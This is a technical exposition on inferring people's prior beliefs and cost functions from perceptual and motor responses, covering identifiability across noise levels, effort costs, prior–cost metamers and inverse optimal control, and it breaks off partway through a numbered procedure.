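$$\pi_2(s) \propto \pi_1(s)\, J(s)^{(p_2-p_1)/4}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the result must still be rescaled to add up to one. Before this rescaling, changing $p$ from 2 to 4 multiplies the inferred prior by $J^{1/2}$, a factor that is twice as large at points where $J$ is four times as large.

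Suppose $J$ is four times higher for vertical lines than for diagonal ones, and an observer who assumes squared error infers that the person expects both equally often. Other assumptions about the exponent would lead to these conclusions from the same responses:

| Assumed cost | Inferred prior for vertical lines, relative to diagonal |
|---|---|
| All misses equally bad | 0.35 |
| $p=1$ | 0.71 |
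| $p=2$ | 1 |
| $p=4$ | 2 |
| $p=8$ | 8 |

(If all misses are equally bad, the person reports the most probable value. This is the limit of the family as $p$ approaches zero, but it enters the formulas as $p=-1$.)

Hahn and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 10,000 responses from a person with squared-error costs and fitting models with other exponents. Every fit recovered the correct precision and explained the data equally well, but the fits returned different priors, much as the formula predicts.

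If precision is the same for every stimulus, $J$ is constant and the exchange leaves the prior unchanged. An observer can then learn the prior but may be unable to learn the exponent.

### What a second noise level adds

While the noise is very small, changing it does not break this tie. The change multiplies $J$ by the same factor at every stimulus, so the same prior still compensates for the same change in exponent. Larger noise can break the tie because the bias formula leaves out terms of order $\sigma^4$. These terms grow faster than the ones it keeps as noise increases, and they differ for most pairs of models.

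Two hypothetical people, Davis and Evans, judge the lengths of lines. For both, the smallest detectable difference is proportional to the length, a pattern called Weber's law. This corresponds to $F(s) = \log s$ and $J = 1/(\sigma^2 s^2)$. Davis minimises squared error, and his prior is proportional to $e^{-s/10}$, with a mean of 10 cm. Evans reports the most probable length, and her prior is proportional to Davis's multiplied by $s^{1.5}$, as the exchange formula requires.

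If $\sigma = 0.1$, so that noise is about 10 percent of the length, Davis and Evans both judge a 10 cm line to be about 10.1 cm on average. If the line appears so briefly that they learn nothing from it, Davis answers with the average of his prior, 10 cm, and Evans with the peak of hers, 15 cm. Between these extremes, their answers move apart gradually as the noise increases.

With only one noise level, a slight change to Evans's prior could hide a small difference between the responses predicted under two cost exponents. With two noise levels, the same prior has to fit both sets of responses. The change that makes the wrong exponent fit at one level will usually fail at the other, which rules that exponent out.

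Hahn and colleagues prove that two different noise levels are enough to separate prior beliefs from error costs for almost all models in their family, provided both levels are small and the observer has enough trials. Experimenters can increase the noise by showing a stimulus for less time or at lower contrast. They do not need to know how much noise this adds, because they can also infer the noise level from the responses.

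The theorem depends on restricting costs to the power family $|a-s|^p$. The rescaling of prior and cost described in the previous section leaves behaviour unchanged at every noise level, but it would make the cost depend on the stimulus as well as the error, and the power family excludes such costs.

That exclusion could be wrong for a particular person. Suppose someone tries to minimise the squared percentage error, $(a-s)^2/s^2$. An observer who assumes ordinary squared error will recover the person's prior multiplied by $1/s^2$, and so will overestimate how likely the person thinks 10 cm lines are, relative to 20 cm lines, by a factor of four. Varying the noise will not reveal the mistake, because the same wrong prior fits the person's behaviour at every noise level.

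### How many levels and how many trials

To see how much data an experiment would need, Hahn and colleagues simulated experiments with one, two or four noise levels and between 2,000 and 40,000 trials in total. They combined uniform and uneven priors with uniform and uneven precision, and used six cost functions with exponents from $p=0$ to $p=8$. They then checked whether the true exponent fitted the simulated data better than the others.

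With one noise level, even 40,000 trials did not always identify the exponent. One intermediate level was sometimes enough, particularly for small exponents, because responses at that level already contain some of the higher-order differences. Two levels generally helped, most of all when one was low and the other high. Four levels usually identified the true exponent or one close to it. Using four levels instead of one may help more than doubling the number of trials.

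An experimenter can also make the stimulus noisy, for instance by showing many small patches with slightly different orientations and asking for the average orientation. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, an earlier conference report on this work, found that either kind of noise can make a model identifiable. The later simulations show that stimulus noise is generally less effective, because it reduces the parts of the bias that are most informative about the cost and makes the responses more scattered.

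The theorem still holds if people occasionally guess or if their hand movements have symmetric random error. The results also extend to tasks in which people only say which of two stimuli is greater. Two noise levels are enough if the comparison stimulus has negligible noise, and three are enough if it does not. Preliminary simulations suggest that these tasks may need more trials.

### Orientation judgements

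Hahn and colleagues tested their predictions on data that de Gardelle, Kouider and Sackur had published in 2010. Participants saw a striped patch for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced its orientation. Shorter displays should make the measurement noisier.

Separate fits to the five conditions gave similar patterns of precision, which was higher for vertical and horizontal orientations than for diagonal ones. The pattern also matched thresholds from an earlier experiment in which people had to tell orientations apart. This supports the claim that an observer can recover precision from estimates at a single noise level.

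The exponent was much harder to identify from one condition. Hahn and colleagues compared models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the data. With 2,000 trials from a single display time, the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. With 2,000 trials drawn from two display times, the difference could exceed 20, at least when the two times produced very different amounts of noise. Since the number of trials was the same, the improvement came from having two noise levels.

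Across all 9,936 trials, a high exponent, such as 8, and a nearly uniform prior fit best. The orientations in the experiment were uniformly distributed, and participants may have learned this. But their precision matched the distribution of orientations in everyday scenes, where vertical and horizontal lines are more common. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the prior and the senses may adapt at different speeds.

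Researchers often assume squared error in such experiments. By the exchange formula, replacing an exponent of 8 with 2 divides the inferred prior by 8 wherever $J$ is four times higher. A researcher who assumed squared error and had data from only one noise level, a small one, would conclude that participants expected vertical and horizontal lines to be rare.

An exponent of 8 is also much higher than the 1.7 that Körding and Wolpert found for pointing. People may judge errors differently in the two tasks, since a participant who reproduces an orientation does not see the cursor miss a target. The exponent for orientation may also partly reflect something the model leaves out. The fits alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, although high exponents clearly fit the data better than low ones within the family.

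### Models that more noise levels cannot separate

The theorem has exceptions, and one of them is a common model of how people judge durations, weights and other magnitudes. It combines Weber's law with a lognormal prior, meaning that the logarithm of the stimulus has a Gaussian prior. Let that Gaussian have mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$. After a measurement $m$, the posterior for the logarithm is also Gaussian, and the best estimate $a$ satisfies

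$$\log a = \frac{\tau^2 m + \sigma^2\left(\mu_0 + c\,\tau^2\right)}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad c = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

The exponent affects the estimate only through $c$, and $c$ appears only in the sum $\mu_0 + c\tau^2$. A change in the centre of the prior can therefore exactly offset a change in the exponent. The sum does not contain $\sigma$, so the same offset works at every noise level.

For example, one person minimises squared error and has a prior for time intervals with a median of 800 milliseconds and $\tau = 0.4$. Another reports the most probable interval and has a prior with the same $\tau$ but a median of 1,017 milliseconds. They give the same answer to every measurement, and both answer 867 milliseconds when they learn nothing from the stimulus. Davis and Evans gave different answers in that case.

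In an experiment by Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018), participants saw a time interval and then reproduced it, and their responses were biased towards the middle of the range. Hahn and colleagues found that Weber's law and a prior close to lognormal described the responses well, but that every exponent fitted equally well. The experiment had only one noise level, so they tested whether more would help by simulating the same task with four. The exponent remained unidentifiable.

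Straub and colleagues had earlier found that a second noise level reduced some of the ambiguity in this kind of model. They considered only costs based on squared error, with an added cost for the action, so they did not have to identify the exponent.

Hahn and colleagues propose changing the prior instead. Before the main trials, participants would practise with intervals that cluster around two values, so that their prior comes to have two peaks. This prior would no longer be lognormal, so a shift in its centre could not offset a change in the exponent. In a simulation with such a prior, the fits identified the correct exponent when there were four noise levels, but not when there was only one.

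No one has reported this experiment with people. It would work only if participants learned the two-peaked distribution and kept the same cost function. It could still work if their senses also adapted, because that would normally take the model out of the exceptional set too.

Hahn and colleagues prove that if models are drawn at random in a particular way, with the prior and the precision chosen independently, the chance of drawing an exception like the lognormal model is zero. Real people may not resemble these random draws. The efficient coding hypothesis holds that the senses become more precise for common stimuli, which would tie precision to experience, and the orientation data support it. The lognormal model is also widely used, which is a good reason to check a particular model by simulation before relying on the theorem.

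### Assumptions about the noise and the cost

The proofs apply when noise is small but give no threshold for how small. Simulations suggest that the results hold at realistic noise levels, and an experimenter can run similar simulations for a planned design. The noise has to be small enough for the theory to apply but varied enough for the differences between models to show up in a few thousand trials.

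The theorem for several noise levels also assumes that noise changes the precision of the senses by the same proportion for every stimulus. Lowering the contrast of an image might reduce precision more for some orientations than for others. In simulations, the models could remain identifiable even then. The proofs cover a single continuous quantity such as length, duration or orientation. Hahn and colleagues expect them to extend to several dimensions, but their framework does not cover discrete states such as the doctor's ill and healthy patients.

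In the small-noise theory, the power family is less restrictive than it seems, because any smooth symmetric cost behaves like a power of the error when errors are small. This argument does not cover asymmetric costs. For example, someone catching a train loses more by arriving a minute late than a minute early, so they aim to arrive early. In simulations, Straub and colleagues found that the estimated centre of the prior correlated strongly with the estimated asymmetry of the cost. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric costs to future work.

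## Effort costs, and whether people keep costs and beliefs apart

A cost based only on the size of an error leaves out the effort of acting. A person whose bean bags keep falling short may expect near targets or fear an overshoot, but they may also dislike long throws. Models of movement often represent this dislike with an effort cost, which depends on the action and not on how close it comes to the target.

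Suppose Ford sees a target at an unknown distance $s$, receives a noisy measurement $m$, and chooses a throwing distance $a$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-s)^2 \mid m\big] + b\,a^2$$

The first term is the expected squared error, and $b$ sets the weight of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s \mid m]}{1+b}$$

If $b = 0.25$, Ford throws 80 percent of the distance at which he believes the target to be.

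Let his prior be Gaussian with a mean of 2 metres and a variance of 1, and let the measurement noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a variance of 0.25. His posterior mean gives the measurement a weight of $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ and the prior mean a weight of 0.2, so it is $0.8m + 0.4$. Dividing by 1.25 gives his policy:

$$a = 0.64\,m + 0.32$$

Grant doesn't mind effort at all, but she expects nearer targets, with a prior mean of 0.89 metres and a variance of 0.44. She gives the measurement a weight of $0.44/(0.44+0.25) = 0.64$, and her prior adds $0.36 \times 0.89 = 0.32$ metres to her estimate. She therefore makes the same throws as Ford.

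Many other combinations of prior and effort cost lead to the same policy:

| Effort weight $b$ | Prior mean | Prior variance | Slope at noise SD 0.5 | Slope at noise SD 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Grant) | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 (Ford) | 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 4.31 | 2.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

With one noise level, the effort weight is only partially identified and could be anything from 0 to just under 0.56. A higher value would require the person to give the measurement a weight of 1 or more, which no prior can produce.

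Doubling the noise makes the agents in the table behave differently from one another. Effort shortens Ford's throws by the same fraction at any noise level, but a prior has more influence when the measurement is noisier. At a noise SD of 1, Ford's policy is $0.40m + 0.80$ and Grant's is $0.31m + 0.62$.

An observer could find both the prior mean and the effort cost by plotting average throws against true distances at two noise levels. Ford's two lines cross at a distance of 2 metres, where he throws 1.6 metres. They cross at his prior mean because a measurement equal to the prior mean leads to the same belief at any noise level. His throw there is 80 percent of the distance, which gives $b = 0.25$. Grant's lines cross at 0.89 metres, where she throws the full distance. The observer can use this method without knowing the noise levels, provided the thrower knows them and has the same prior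 and costs in both conditions.

Fear of overshooting changes the throws differently. Hill has Ford's prior and no effort cost, but he minds an overshoot four times as much as an undershoot of the same size. With squared errors, his best throw is 0.55 posterior standard deviations below his posterior mean, which is 0.25 metres at a noise SD of 0.5. At that noise level, someone with symmetric costs and a prior mean of 0.77 metres would throw just as short. At a noise SD of 1, Hill throws 0.39 metres below his posterior mean, while the lower prior mean would shorten the throw by 0.61 metres. A second noise level therefore helps distinguish the two explanations here too, although the previous section's theorem on noise levels covers only symmetric error costs.

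### Using a neural network as the agent

In real movements, unlike the Gaussian case, longer throws scatter more and people's costs may not be quadratic. The best action then usually has no formula, so an observer who wants to try thousands of possible priors and costs has to solve the agent's problem numerically for each combination. Straub and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to approximate the optimal agent.

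The network takes a measurement and a set of values for the agent's parameters, which describe its prior, sensory noise, motor noise and cost function, and outputs an action. At each training step, the program samples possible states from the agent's posterior and possible results of the network's action given the motor noise. It averages the agent's cost over these samples and adjusts the network to reduce that average. Training doesn't require the correct actions in advance, because it minimizes the agent's expected cost directly. It takes 500,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and each family of cost functions needs its own network.

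The observer then uses the trained network to predict what a person would do after each possible measurement, under any given setting of the parameters. These predictions let the observer calculate how probable the person's actual responses are, and how a small change in each parameter would alter that probability. A sampling algorithm called NUTS uses both results to draw parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Drawing 20,000 settings for an experiment with 60 trials took ten seconds.

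To check the method, Straub and colleagues simulated 100 people with squared-error costs, for which the best action has a formula. The network recovered their parameters as accurately as the formula did. In these tests, the observer knew the level of sensory noise. When the observer did not know it, the width of the prior and the sensory noise were hard to estimate separately, because behaviour depended mainly on their ratio. A researcher can address this by measuring sensory noise in a separate experiment.

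In their model, people also fall short because the scatter of a movement grows in proportion to its size, so shorter movements are more precise. A person who minimises squared error should therefore aim low, even with accurate beliefs and no dislike of effort. If the scatter is about 20 percent of the movement's size, the average response should be 4 percent below the posterior mean.

### Simulated people who fall short

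Straub and colleagues simulated a person who minded overshoots about 2.4 times as much as undershoots. The posterior included the true parameters, but it also showed the correlation mentioned in the previous section between the centre of the prior and the asymmetry of the cost. The responses fitted a person who expected near targets about as well as one who expected farther targets but minded overshooting more. Across 100 simulated experiments, giving the method the true value of either parameter made its estimate of the other more accurate.

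They found the same problem with effort, using the cost

$$\beta\,(r-s)^2 + (1-\beta)\,r^2$$

where $r$ is the response after motor noise. A lower $\beta$ means that effort matters more, and Ford's effort weight of 0.25 corresponds to $\beta = 0.8$. The best action is $\beta$ times what it would be without the effort term. In their lognormal model, moving the centre of the prior also multiplies every action by a constant, so at a single noise level a lower prior can imitate an effort cost exactly.

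How much the prior must change to mimic an effort cost depends on the sensory noise. One simulated person had an effort cost with $\beta = 0.9$ and a prior centred on 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. If the noise is also 0.2, someone without an effort cost behaves identically if their prior is centred on 1.2. If the noise is 0.1, that prior has to be centred on 0.89, so no single prior can replace the effort cost at both noise levels.

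The simulations supported this. The method estimated both the prior and the effort cost with good precision from 45 trials at each noise level. The estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated when all 90 trials were at either level alone.

In the same kind of lognormal model, varying the noise can separate the effect of effort from that of the prior, because effort shortens a movement by the same fraction at every noise level, but it cannot separate a higher cost exponent from a shifted prior.

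### Effort in human movements

Straub and colleagues also fitted seven cost functions to existing data from three tasks: throwing bean bags, sliding a simulated puck and producing a specified force. Three of the functions were symmetric, two added an effort term to a symmetric cost, and two were asymmetric. The researchers illustrated the results with one participant from each task.

The bean-bag thrower aimed at targets between 0.9 and 3.4 metres away, and tended to overshoot near targets and undershoot far ones. In the fits, a prior centred close to the average target distance of 2.15 metres explained this pattern. The fits also slightly favoured an asymmetric cost.

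The result for the puck was inconclusive. The participant held down a button to set how far the puck would slide, and tended to make it stop slightly short. The estimates of the prior were very uncertain, and no cost function clearly fitted better than the others. Many explanations could account for the participant's errors because they were small.

The third participant produced forces of 10 to 160 newtons quite accurately. A cost function that added an effort term to absolute error fitted best. The prior inferred for this participant depended heavily on the assumed cost function, so a researcher who had tried only one might have reported a precise but wrong estimate of that prior.

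Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2025), in *Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making*, extended the method to compare cost functions for everyone in a task at once, using a model that treats participants as members of a population with similar parameters. They applied it to the same three tasks and two others, in which people reproduced time intervals or distances they had cycled. Asymmetric costs, rather than squared error, fitted best in all five tasks, and in four the best-fitting cost included an effort term. In the puck task, though, the estimated effort cost was close to zero, which makes sense because the task requires only pressing a button.

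The inferred priors mostly overlapped with the actual range of stimuli, which makes the fits more credible. In the force task, however, participants seemed to expect larger forces than the experimenters used. The table above suggests caution about this result, because a higher prior and a higher effort cost can offset each other. People with accurate beliefs and a smaller dislike of effort might have responded similarly. Niehues and colleagues generally found no identifiability problems, but their group-level estimates of the prior and effort cost were wide in the force and puck tasks. They suggest adding more levels of sensory noise.

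The same researchers reported a similar pattern in a wider set of published experiments (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, conference poster). Asymmetric costs again fitted best in every dataset, and most of these costs included effort. Data with several noise levels made it possible to distinguish priors from effort costs.

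These comparisons are good evidence against using squared error by default, but weaker evidence about why people undershoot, because an effort term also penalizes an overshoot more than an undershoot of the same size. The 2025 models also assume that people perceive every stimulus on a logarithmic scale. If that is wrong for some task, the fitted cost function may partly reflect that error.

### Whether people have separate priors and costs

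All these fits treat a person as combining a prior and a cost function to choose an action. People might instead learn what to do by trial and error. Ford's policy is a straight line, so he could learn its slope and intercept from feedback without knowing how targets are distributed or how much effort matters to him. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* points out that in most experiments, simpler algorithms without direct access to priors, likelihoods or costs can also produce the optimal behaviour.

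The two kinds of learner would respond differently to a change in effort. Suppose Ford gets a bean bag so light that throwing it takes no effort. If he keeps his prior and costs separate, he can drop the effort cost and immediately switch to $0.8m + 0.4$. If he has learned only the line, he will keep throwing short until feedback corrects him. An observer who fitted a prior and an effort cost to his earlier throws would predict his behaviour correctly only in the first case.

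Experimenters can change the prior or the costs and see whether people adapt. For example, in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar, 2012), people reproduced time intervals from distributions that ranged from uniform to highly skewed or two-peaked, and the experimenters also varied how errors translated into feedback. But adapting doesn't by itself show that people represent priors and costs separately, because someone who learns by trial and error will also adapt if the best policy changes.

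Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, therefore changed the prior and the cost together in a way that left the best policy the same. They call such pairs "metamers", a term from colour science for lights that look identical but have different spectra. Someone who has learned only the policy can carry on as before, but someone who has learned the prior and the cost separately has to update both, and may depart from the best policy while doing so.

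The logic is easier to see with Ford's and Grant's numbers. Suppose an experimenter draws targets from Ford's prior and charges people $0.25a^2$ for each throw, which is otherwise effortless. Once people have learned the task, the experimenter removes the charge and draws targets from Grant's prior. The best response to a measurement of 1 metre is 0.96 metres both before and after the switch. During the switch, learners could respond in several ways:

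| What the person has learned so far | Response to a 1-metre measurement |
|---|---|
| Only the policy | 0.96 |
| That the charge has gone, but not the new distribution | 1.20 |
| The new distribution, but not that the charge has gone | 0.77 |
| Half of each change | 0.99 |

A temporary departure from 0.96 would suggest that the person represents the prior and the cost separately. Its absence would be harder to interpret, because someone who learns both changes at the same speed hardly departs from the best policy (last row).

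Sohn and Jazayeri used this approach in two experiments that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. One tested interval timing, and the other tested visuomotor rotation, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people have to compensate. Only the timing results supported the Bayesian strategy, in which people have separate internal models of priors and costs.

The difference may come from how easily people can learn each task by correcting their errors. If a cursor lands to the left of its target, a person can aim further right next time without estimating how often each rotation occurs. A time interval is over before the person responds, so learning which intervals are likely may be more useful. This explanation is speculative, and the people in the rotation task might also have learned separate priors and costs but updated them at similar speeds.

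The rotation result matters for other pointing experiments, including the one by Körding and Wolpert in which the computer shifted where people's movements landed. People may have learned that task by correcting their errors too. If so, the exponent of 1.67 would summarize how they behaved after practice, but it might not predict what they would do immediately after the payoffs changed.

### When effort changes a judgement

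Even if people represent beliefs and costs separately, one may influence the other. In the forward problem, we assume that costs affect only the choice of action, not the belief. Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) found reasons to doubt this assumption in *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*.

Participants watched moving dots and judged whether they were drifting left or right, answering by moving a handle with the left or right hand. The experimenters gradually increased the resistance of the left handle until it was 1.8 times that of the right. Most participants did not notice, but they began to answer "left" less often. The point at which they gave both answers equally often shifted by 4.3 percentage points of motion coherence, the strength of the common motion among the dots. Eight of the ten participants showed the effect.

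This alone is compatible with stable beliefs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 unit, moving the left handle costs an extra 0.1, and both directions are equally likely beforehand. The best policy is to answer "left" only if the probability of leftward motion exceeds 55 percent. An observer who ignored the effort would wrongly conclude that the person expected leftward motion only 45 percent of the time.

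Hagura and colleagues tested whether the effect went beyond avoiding the heavier handle by asking 14 new participants to alternate between ten answers with the handles and ten spoken answers. For half of them, the right handle became heavier instead of the left. Saying "left" takes no more effort than saying "right", so an agent with separate beliefs and costs should ignore the handles when speaking. But the manual answers shifted by 7.1 points, and the spoken answers shifted by 3.0 points in the same direction. Twelve of the 14 participants showed the effect in each task.

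Hagura and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether participants had merely come to avoid the word "left". They told 12 people which direction of motion to look for and asked them to say "yes" or "no" to whether the dots showed any. After using a heavier left handle, participants became more reluctant to report leftward motion but not rightward motion. Their ability to detect motion in either direction did not change. Hagura and colleagues concluded that the heavier handle had affected the judgement about the dots as well as the choice of hand.

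They then used response times to investigate how the bias arose. In a diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence over time and answers when the total reaches one of two bounds. The heavier handle might bias the evidence itself or move the starting point closer to the bound for the easier answer. In data from 45 participants, the second explanation fitted much better. On a measure roughly like a probability, the model with only a shifted starting point scored 0.79, the one with only biased evidence scored 0.0006, and the one with both scored 0.21. The experimenters had not recorded response times for spoken answers, so this comparison covers only the manual ones.

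A shifted starting point still doesn't show whether the cost changed the belief, because either a new belief or a new cost could move it. The starting point can combine the prior odds and the relative cost of the two errors by multiplying them, as the threshold does in the doctor's decision. The spoken answers are better evidence, because the cost of moving the handles no longer applied. An observer who assumed that the error costs were unchanged would have to infer that the participants expected less motion in the direction of the heavier handle, although the experimenters had changed only the handles.

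The bias may also be a temporary adjustment that doesn't change what people expect to see. In the detection experiment, it faded over seven spoken answers, and Hagura and colleagues estimate that it lasted 9 to 16 seconds. This short duration also complicates another of their experiments, in which participants first felt the unequal resistance while following arrows instead of judging dots. The participants showed a similar bias afterwards, which seemed to suggest that experiencing the effort was enough to cause it. The journal's reviewers questioned this, and Hagura and colleagues accepted that the bias might have arisen during the later judgements, when one handle was still heavier.

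Effort can therefore still influence spoken answers, so experimenters who want to measure beliefs without that influence could ask before introducing the unequal effort, or wait for its influence to fade. The evidence does not show that every cost alters beliefs, or that the effect is usually large, but even a small effect can mislead an observer who uses a change in costs to identify beliefs.

For example, a fine of 1 unit for missed illnesses should raise Dr Adams's inverse threshold from 1 to 1.25. Suppose the fine also makes illness seem slightly more likely to her, so that her prior rises from 20 to 22 percent. Her inverse threshold then rises to 1.41. An observer who assumed that her prior had stayed the same would conclude that it was 29 percent all along, and that a miss cost her 2.4 units before the fine, about 40 percent less than the true cost of 4.

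The value of a goal may also affect how much effort people expect it to require, contrary to the standard assumption that the two are independent. Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione tested this in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*, using 46 participants and treadmill routes randomly paired with rewards.

Such a link would affect predictions about incentives. If an experimenter doubled the penalty for errors, Ford should throw 89 percent of the distance to where he believes the target is, up from 80 percent. If the higher stakes also made throwing seem 20 percent more effortful, he would throw only 87 percent. An observer who assumed his effort cost had stayed the same would underestimate how much the new penalty mattered to him.

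## Inferring costs from continuous control under uncertainty

Someone steering a car or following a moving light with a pointer keeps acting and gets new information between actions, unlike someone throwing a bean bag, who makes one decision per throw. Researchers usually model such continuous behaviour as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Like the single-decision models in earlier sections, a POMDP has a latent state, noisy observations, actions and costs. It also specifies the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent tries to minimise its total expected cost over all the steps.

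The agent carries its belief from each step to the next. If $b(s)$ is its probability for state $s$ before it acts, then after action $a$ and a new observation $m$ its belief becomes

$$b'(s') \propto p(m \mid s')\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the action. The likelihood then corrects the prediction, as in a single use of Bayes' rule.

For example, the sore-throat doctor put the probability of infection at one third after a positive test. Suppose she waits a day, and a quarter of infections clear up on their own overnight. Her prediction for the next morning is 25 percent. If a second test is negative, her belief falls to 4 percent. If she had instead given an antibiotic that clears 85 percent of infections overnight, her prediction before the second test would have been 5 percent. An observer inferring her beliefs therefore has to track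 both her test results and her actions.

Because the agent cares about the total cost, a good action can look like a mistake on its own. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) describes an experiment in which people searched an irregular shape for a hidden target with either one or two eye movements. People with two movements aimed the first at a spot where they were less likely to find the target than at the best single spot, because the two movements together then covered more of the shape. An observer who assumed that people always choose the best next movement might conclude that these people had misjudged where the target could be.

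Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs with discrete states and actions in 2011. They assumed that the observer knows how the task works and, when working from recorded behaviour, what the agent observed. The observer can then calculate the agent's belief with the formula above. Experimenters who study people and animals usually can't do this, because much of the noise arises inside the nervous system.

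Movements also involve continuous quantities, such as position and speed. Control engineers use the term "inverse optimal control" for inferring costs from movements. Rawat and Rust treat it as closely related to inverse reinforcement learning.

### A filter and a gain

The easiest continuous POMDPs to solve are linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, which have linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The best policy for these problems uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the noisy observations and a feedback gain to turn that estimate into an action.

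Suppose a person holds a spring-loaded pointer and tries to keep it on a target. The spring pulls the pointer back to zero, so holding it further out takes more effort. Moving the pointer has no effect on the target. At each step the person receives a measurement $m_t$ of the target's position, updates an estimate $\hat s_t$ and sets the pointer to $a_t$:

$$\hat s_t = \hat s_{t-1} + K\,(m_t - \hat s_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = L\,\hat s_t$$

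The filter gain $K$ is the share of each new discrepancy that the person adds to the estimate. The control gain $L$ is the share of the estimated distance that the person's pointing covers.

The costs determine $L$. If the person pays $(a-s)^2 + b\,a^2$ at each step, then $L = 1/(1+b)$, as for Ford's throws in the previous section. The person's beliefs about noise determine $K$. If they believe that the target moves by a random amount with variance $q$ at each step, and that their measurements have noise with variance $r$, the filter gain settles at the value for which

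$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{q}{r}$$

A person who trusts their eyes, or expects the target to move a lot, has a high $K$. In LQG problems, the best filter does not depend on the costs, and the best control gain does not depend on the noise. Engineers call this the separation principle.

Suppose Irwin has a filter gain of 0.5 and a control gain of 0.4, and Jones has a filter gain of 0.25 and a control gain of 0.8. Irwin has the better eyesight, or thinks so, but minds effort six times as much ($b = 1.5$ against 0.25). The target jumps by one unit and then stays where it is. On average, they respond as follows:

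| Step after the jump | Irwin's estimate | Irwin's pointer | Jones's estimate | Jones's pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 |

Irwin's and Jones's first responses are the same because they depend only on the product $KL$. An observer who saw only one response per jump would face the same ambiguity as with Ford and Grant at a single noise level. Later responses resolve the ambiguity, because the observer can infer $L$ from the level at which the pointer settles and $K$ from how quickly it gets there. The remaining distance shrinks by a half at each step for Irwin and by a quarter for Jones.

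Even an observer who knows the filter gain $K$ can infer only the ratio of $q$ to $r$. Someone with poor eyesight who expects large movements can have the same gain as someone with good eyesight who expects small ones.

### Swapping the two gains

The time course is less informative when the person moves a cursor that stays where they leave it. Effort then depends on how far they move the cursor at each step, and the best policy is to close a fraction $L$ of the estimated gap each time. Moore has a filter gain of 0.5 and a control gain of 0.4, while Nash has a filter gain of 0.4 and a control gain of 0.5. After a jump, both cover 20 percent of the distance in one step, 42 percent in two and 60 percent in three, and they match at every later step.

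The match is exact because the target's movement reaches the cursor through two stages of smoothing, and their order makes no difference. Sensory noise passes through the same two stages, so the scatter it causes doesn't distinguish Moore from Nash either. Moore thinks his measurement noise has twice the variance of the target's movement, and his effort weight is 3.75. Nash thinks his has 3.75 times the variance, and his effort weight is 2.

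An observer can tell Moore and Nash apart by nudging the cursor. If both can see the cursor clearly and the target has not moved, Moore will correct 40 percent of the nudge in the next step and Nash 50 percent, because correcting it does not require a new estimate of the target. Random slips of the hand act as small nudges, so ordinary tracking data may already be enough to tell the two apart.

An observer who knows the control gain exactly still has to infer the costs from it. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) describes earlier work that does this by solving a system of matrix inequalities. The solution need not be unique. Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the gain unchanged, as in single choices. With one control and a two-component state, such as a gap and a speed, a constant gain has two numbers, while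 a general quadratic cost has three free numbers even after this rescaling. Researchers therefore usually assume a particular form for the cost and estimate only a few weights.

### When noise depends on the action

The separation principle fails if the noise depends on what the agent does, as it does for people, whose larger movements scatter more.

Suppose the hand's position after a reach has a standard deviation of 20 percent of the reach's length, and a person sees their own hand with an error whose standard deviation is 2 cm. After a 10 cm reach, the hand's position has a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the person should give equal weight to what they see and to where they expected the hand to be. After a 5 cm reach, the standard deviation is only 1 cm, and they should give what they see a weight of 0.2. Someone who moves in smaller steps to save effort will therefore respond less to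 visual feedback. An observer who assumed the scatter was the same for every reach might conclude that this person had worse eyesight.

An agent's cost function may also include the effort of thinking. *Frugal inference for control* (2025) models an agent whose cost function penalises errors, movement and the amount of information its belief contains about the state. The agent jointly chooses how carefully to estimate the state and how to act. A vague belief could then come from poor sensing or from a reluctance to spend mental effort.

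The effects of costs and perception are also hard to tell apart when an agent acts to learn. Someone who has lost a key in a dim room may first walk to the lamp, although the lamp is in the wrong direction. An observer who did not know how badly the person could see might think that the person liked being near the lamp.

### Estimating a belief the observer cannot see

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, developed a way to infer costs when noise depends on the action and the observer sees only the movement. The observer doesn't see the agent's observations, its belief or its muscle commands. In effect, the observer maintains a belief about the agent's belief and updates it after each step, as follows:

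1. Choose trial values for the unknown costs and solve the agent's problem for them. This gives a filter and a control gain.
2. Use these to predict how the true state and the agent's estimate will change together over the next step. The next pair depends only on the current pair and on random noise.
3. Calculate how probable the state that the agent actually reached was under this prediction.
4. Use that state to revise the distribution over the agent's estimate, and return to step 2 until the movement ends.

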